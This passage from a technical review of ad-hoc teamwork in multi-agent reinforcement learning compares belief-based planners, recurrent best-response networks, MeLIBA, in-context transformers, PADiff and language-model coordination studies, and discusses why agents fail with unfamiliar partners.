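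RL-BR may still have beliefs of a kind. Its network has a memory and can learn to store whatever matters about the past, including clues about the partner. The policy that maximises its average return over the training partners is the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior, which POTMMCP also approaches with more search. Suppose a network trains only with partners who yield with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, then meets the partner who yields with probability 0.7. If training were perfect, the network would need the same sightings as the exact planner before it started going, and would lose just as much.

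The network's advantage therefore can't come from a better objective. One possible source is histories that no known partner could produce, where the planner's posterior is undefined and its particles run out, but the network still outputs an action, which may be sensible. The other possible source is imperfect training. A network that has only partly learned to tell its partners apart will play a compromise that suits most of them. It will score slightly lower with known partners, but may be less likely to confidently treat a new partner as the wrong type.

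Several measurements could separate these explanations:

- **Generalisation to new histories.** Researchers could record when an episode first becomes impossible under every known policy. If the network's advantage appears only after that point, generalisation is the likely cause.
- **Imperfect identification.** They could train a small classifier to read the partner's identity from the network's memory. If it is much less certain than the planner's posterior, the network is probably playing a compromise.
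- **Particle error.** The comparison of exact beliefs with particles described earlier would show how much return the planners lose this way. Cooperative-Reaching is small enough for it.

Some evidence suggests that particle error is not the whole explanation. The planners also used particles with known partners, where POTMMCP matched RL-BR at 20 seconds per move. Particle error could explain the gap with unknown partners only if it gets worse when the partner is unexpected. This is plausible because unexpected observations eliminate more particles, but the study did not report how many survived.

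The network's advantage also requires a lot of computation. The sixty networks in the study each trained for up to 48 hours on 32 processors, for a total of up to 92,000 processor-hours, or more than ten years on a single processor. A new list of partners would require training again, whereas adding a sixth policy to POTMMCP's list of five requires at most eleven new pairings, which take about three hours to simulate at one second per episode. RL-BR also cannot improve its policy during play, which likely explains many of its crashes in the driving task.

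### MeLIBA: learning the belief and the policy together

Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, propose an intermediate approach called MeLIBA. It keeps an explicit belief about the partner, but a neural network learns how to represent and update that belief. The designer supplies a prior over partner policies and draws training partners from it.

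MeLIBA describes each partner with two sets of numbers. The "character" m stays the same throughout the game, while the "mental state" mₜ can change at every step. For a driver, m might represent general caution and mₜ how often the other car has recently given way. MeLIBA thus uses a continuous space instead of a list of types, so a new driver could lie between two familiar ones.

One network, the encoder, turns the history into a probability distribution q over m and mₜ. Another, the decoder, uses them to predict the partner's future actions. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

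E[ln p(future actions | m, mₜ)] − D(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is the KL divergence between the new belief and the previous one, so the belief moves only as far as better predictions justify. A policy network then receives the game state and the mean and variance of the belief. Because the variance indicates how uncertain the belief is, the network can learn to gather information before committing itself, as HBA does through search.

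Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA in thirteen rounds of the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 8 and the other 0. If both swerve, they get 1 each, and if both go straight, they get −1 each. Depending on its type, the partner swerves only after MeLIBA has swerved once, twice or three times in a row. An agent that knows the partner's type can therefore collect 8 points every two, three or four rounds.

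MeLIBA quickly learned the Bayes-optimal strategy, which is to keep swerving until the partner swerves and so reveals its type. Its estimate of the partner's character separated the three types after one or two rounds. A version without the mental state did worse because it could not keep count of the swerves. A method that gave the policy only a random sample from the belief, with no measure of uncertainty, did worse still. But RL², a network with memory and no explicit belief, also learned the best strategy, so this game does not show that an explicit belief is necessary. Zintgraf and colleagues report that MeLIBA did better than such networks in other tests.

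The partners in the game of chicken were the same three types as in training, so the result doesn't show how MeLIBA handles partners outside the prior. If a new partner waited for five swerves in a row, an exact posterior would be undefined by the fourth round, because every known type would have swerved by then. MeLIBA's encoder would still produce a belief, but its training doesn't determine whether that belief is useful. A continuous space of types can represent new partners, but it doesn't ensure that the encoder places them correctly.

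### In-context learning with new teammates

A network might cope better if it learned how to adapt, instead of learning responses to particular partners. In-context reinforcement learning tries to achieve this with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer receives the history of play as input and should improve as the history grows, while its weights stay fixed. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two such methods:

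- **Algorithm Distillation (AD)** trains on records of other agents as they learn, from their first random moves to expert play. The transformer predicts each next action. If it picks up the pattern of improvement, it should continue that pattern with a new teammate.
- **Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT)** trains on examples of expert play. It receives a set of past transitions and predicts what an expert would do in the current situation. The transitions should tell it which teammate it has.

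The task was a cooking game in which each player sees only a 5 × 5 area. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. For each kitchen, Jing and colleagues trained a new agent with each of 80 teammates and recorded its learning. The teammates came from four methods for producing varied partners, including fictitious co-play and L-BRDiv. After filtering, each kitchen's data set held about 150 million steps.

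The test teammates were hand-written programs from four families, with five versions of each. They typically chose a different action from the training teammates in more than half of situations. The "recipe-aware" family contributes little without help. The "territory" family mostly stays in one part of the kitchen, and the "assembly line" family specialises in particular jobs. The "utility greedy" family can do the whole task alone. Each teammate kept the same policy for 100 episodes, which gave the transformer plenty of time to adapt.

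These are the average returns over six familiar kitchens:

| Test teammates | AD | DPT | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Overall, the trained agents did hardly better than an agent that acts at random. In four of the kitchens, however, good and bad agents got almost the same scores. With a utility greedy teammate, AD and DPT always scored 40 there, and the random agent scored between 35 and 40, because the teammate did nearly all the work. Jing and colleagues do not report what a best response would score with each teammate, so it is unclear how much better an adaptive agent could have done.

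The other two kitchens are more informative. In one, AD averaged 5.5 and DPT 9.1, compared with 0.2 for random actions, so both had learned something useful. In the other, they averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while the random agent scored 0. The trained agents could deliver food but often delivered the wrong dish.

In two kitchens that were also new, AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and the random agent 8.0. In one of these kitchens, the cooking pot and the serving area had swapped positions. With a utility greedy teammate in that kitchen, the random agent earned 17.9 and the trained agents about 3 or less, presumably because the behaviour they had learned in training got in the teammate's way.

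The clearest evidence of poor adaptation is that Jing and colleagues found little improvement in average returns between the first 20 and the last 20 of the 100 episodes. A flat curve could also mean that an agent had adapted within the first episode, but then its returns should have been high from the start. Unusual teammates don't fully explain the result, because the curves stayed nearly flat even with new teammates that came from the same training methods as the old ones, although returns were somewhat higher.

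Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. Showing the agents their teammate's actions raised AD's average in the hardest kitchen from −7.9 to −3.6, still below random play. Larger transformers helped a little, as did replacing AD's transformer with a recurrent network. AMAGO, a method that learns to maximise return instead of predicting actions, averaged 8.3 in the familiar kitchens, almost the same as AD.

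AD's short context may have hurt its performance. The standard context held 500 steps, or about five episodes, which is about 3 per cent of the 14,600 steps in a full learning record. A stretch that short probably contained little improvement for AD to imitate. Extending the context to as many as 10,000 steps helped in some cases but did not change the result in the hardest kitchen.

Jing and colleagues conclude that the transformers failed to infer who their partner was. The results fit this explanation, but the transformers could also have recognised their partner without knowing how to respond. Testing whether a transformer's internal state predicts the teammate's family would help to distinguish these explanations.

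### PADiff: better scores with unseen teammates

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success with a diffusion model in *PADiff*. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way of cooperating, even when several would work. Their model starts with a random action and refines it in steps, guided by the recent states of the game, so the same state can lead to different actions, such as passing the ball or shooting. In training, the model also predicts the team's future reward and a future state, which encourages it to represent what its teammates are trying to do.

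Chan and colleagues trained the agent on recorded games with three populations of teammates and tested it with a fourth. The test populations held either four or eight policies. PADiff had the highest average return in every test:

| Task | PADiff, 4 policies | Next best, 4 policies | PADiff, 8 policies | Next best, 8 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 67.0 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.1 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
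| Overcooked | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Chan and colleagues report an average gain of 35 per cent over the next best method. The average falls to 17 per cent without the foraging task, where every score is close to zero and gains of 0.05 are therefore large in percentage terms. Removing either prediction from training lowered returns substantially, so learning to anticipate the team seems to help even without a list of types.

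However, the experiments do not show how robust PADiff is, because they include no scores with the training teammates for comparison. An agent can score highest with new partners because it plays the game better. PADiff also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, and the experiments did not compare it with a planner.

### When language models work together

Agents built on language models start with much broader experience than RL-BR, and they can discuss a plan with their partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in 6 × 6 mazes. Each agent in a pair received a map with about half the squares hidden, so the two had to share what they knew and agree on every move. The score was the fraction of the route they completed, and could be negative if they moved away from the goal.

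Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, even when they had to combine the two incomplete maps themselves. Almost all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves. In one failed attempt, one copy gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. They followed different conventions even though they were identical and could talk to each other.

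A pair of different models usually did no better than two copies of the stronger model, and could do worse than two copies of the weaker one. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini, for example, each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. O3 usually opened by defining a coordinate system and describing its map, but when it went second it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, while bringing o3 in later helped less.

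These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have trouble. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier models struggle to coordinate even in very simple games. They attribute this largely to a poor understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that instructions can make a large difference. In a difficult game, the model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.7 per cent on coordination when given only the basic rules, and 8.8 per cent with the coordination rules and specific cues during play.

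*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results from games where players must make matching choices without communicating. The more than 20 models tested often did as well as people or better by choosing options that stand out, but they consistently failed when this required numerical common sense or cultural knowledge. Similar training may help here, because models that favour the same options can match choices without inferring anything about each other.

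*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar advantage in the card game Hanabi. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. The SAD policies that Muglich and colleagues tested lost about three quarters of their score when they played with each other instead of with their own copies. The language models played less well but lost much less by changing partners. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from only one pair of models.

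None of these experiments tests a belief-based planner with partners outside its prior. A language model has no known policy set, so nobody can say which partners are outside it. In the maze task, the partner also adapts and communicates, and a pair can fail because either agent reads the map badly. The drop in performance with identical copies shows that agents can fail to cooperate even with the most familiar partner possible.

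*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test by giving a language-model agent an explicit belief. In a cooking game with unseen partners, the agent keeps a posterior over the skill its partner is currently using, such as fetching ingredients. It interrupts its plan when the partner's recent actions are too improbable under the skill it thought most likely. It checks this before updating the belief, because the update might favour another skill that makes the same actions look probable.

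Goel and colleagues measured how often an agent correctly identified its partner's skill but still chose an action that did not complement it. Their method greatly reduced this error. Simpler rules for deciding when to replan earned similar rewards, but they replanned more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often as Goel's method. The explicit belief therefore reduced computation more clearly than it raised the reward. The belief also covers only a fixed set of skills, so a partner using an unlisted skill would cause the same problem as a driver missing from a planner's list.

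### Narrow experience or poor adaptation?

The main problem for the POSGGym planners is their narrow list of possible partner policies. They adapted well to partners whose policies were on the list, but they could not identify any other policy by updating their beliefs.

The in-context agents have the opposite weakness. They trained on data from 80 varied teammates, compared with five or six for RL-BR, yet barely improved over 100 episodes. Training on even more teammates might raise their average score, but an agent that does not use its history would still treat every teammate alike. The hand-written test teammates made the task harder, so narrow experience probably contributed to the weak results too.

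RL-BR's returns fell with new partners. It may still have done well because it recognised useful similarities, or because it adapted too little to be misled. The evidence does not separate these explanations, because Schwartz and colleagues did not measure how much RL-BR adapts to any partner. If the second is right, adapting little would help it with unknown partners but limit its return with known ones.

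Agents can therefore cope with new partners without an explicit belief, and having one is not the only cause of failure. In the *NestRL* tests, the agent that inferred what its partner was doing lost the most performance with held-out partners, and the one trained to work with adaptive partners lost the least. An agent's training experience and whether it learns to use its history seem to matter more than whether it stores its beliefs as probabilities.
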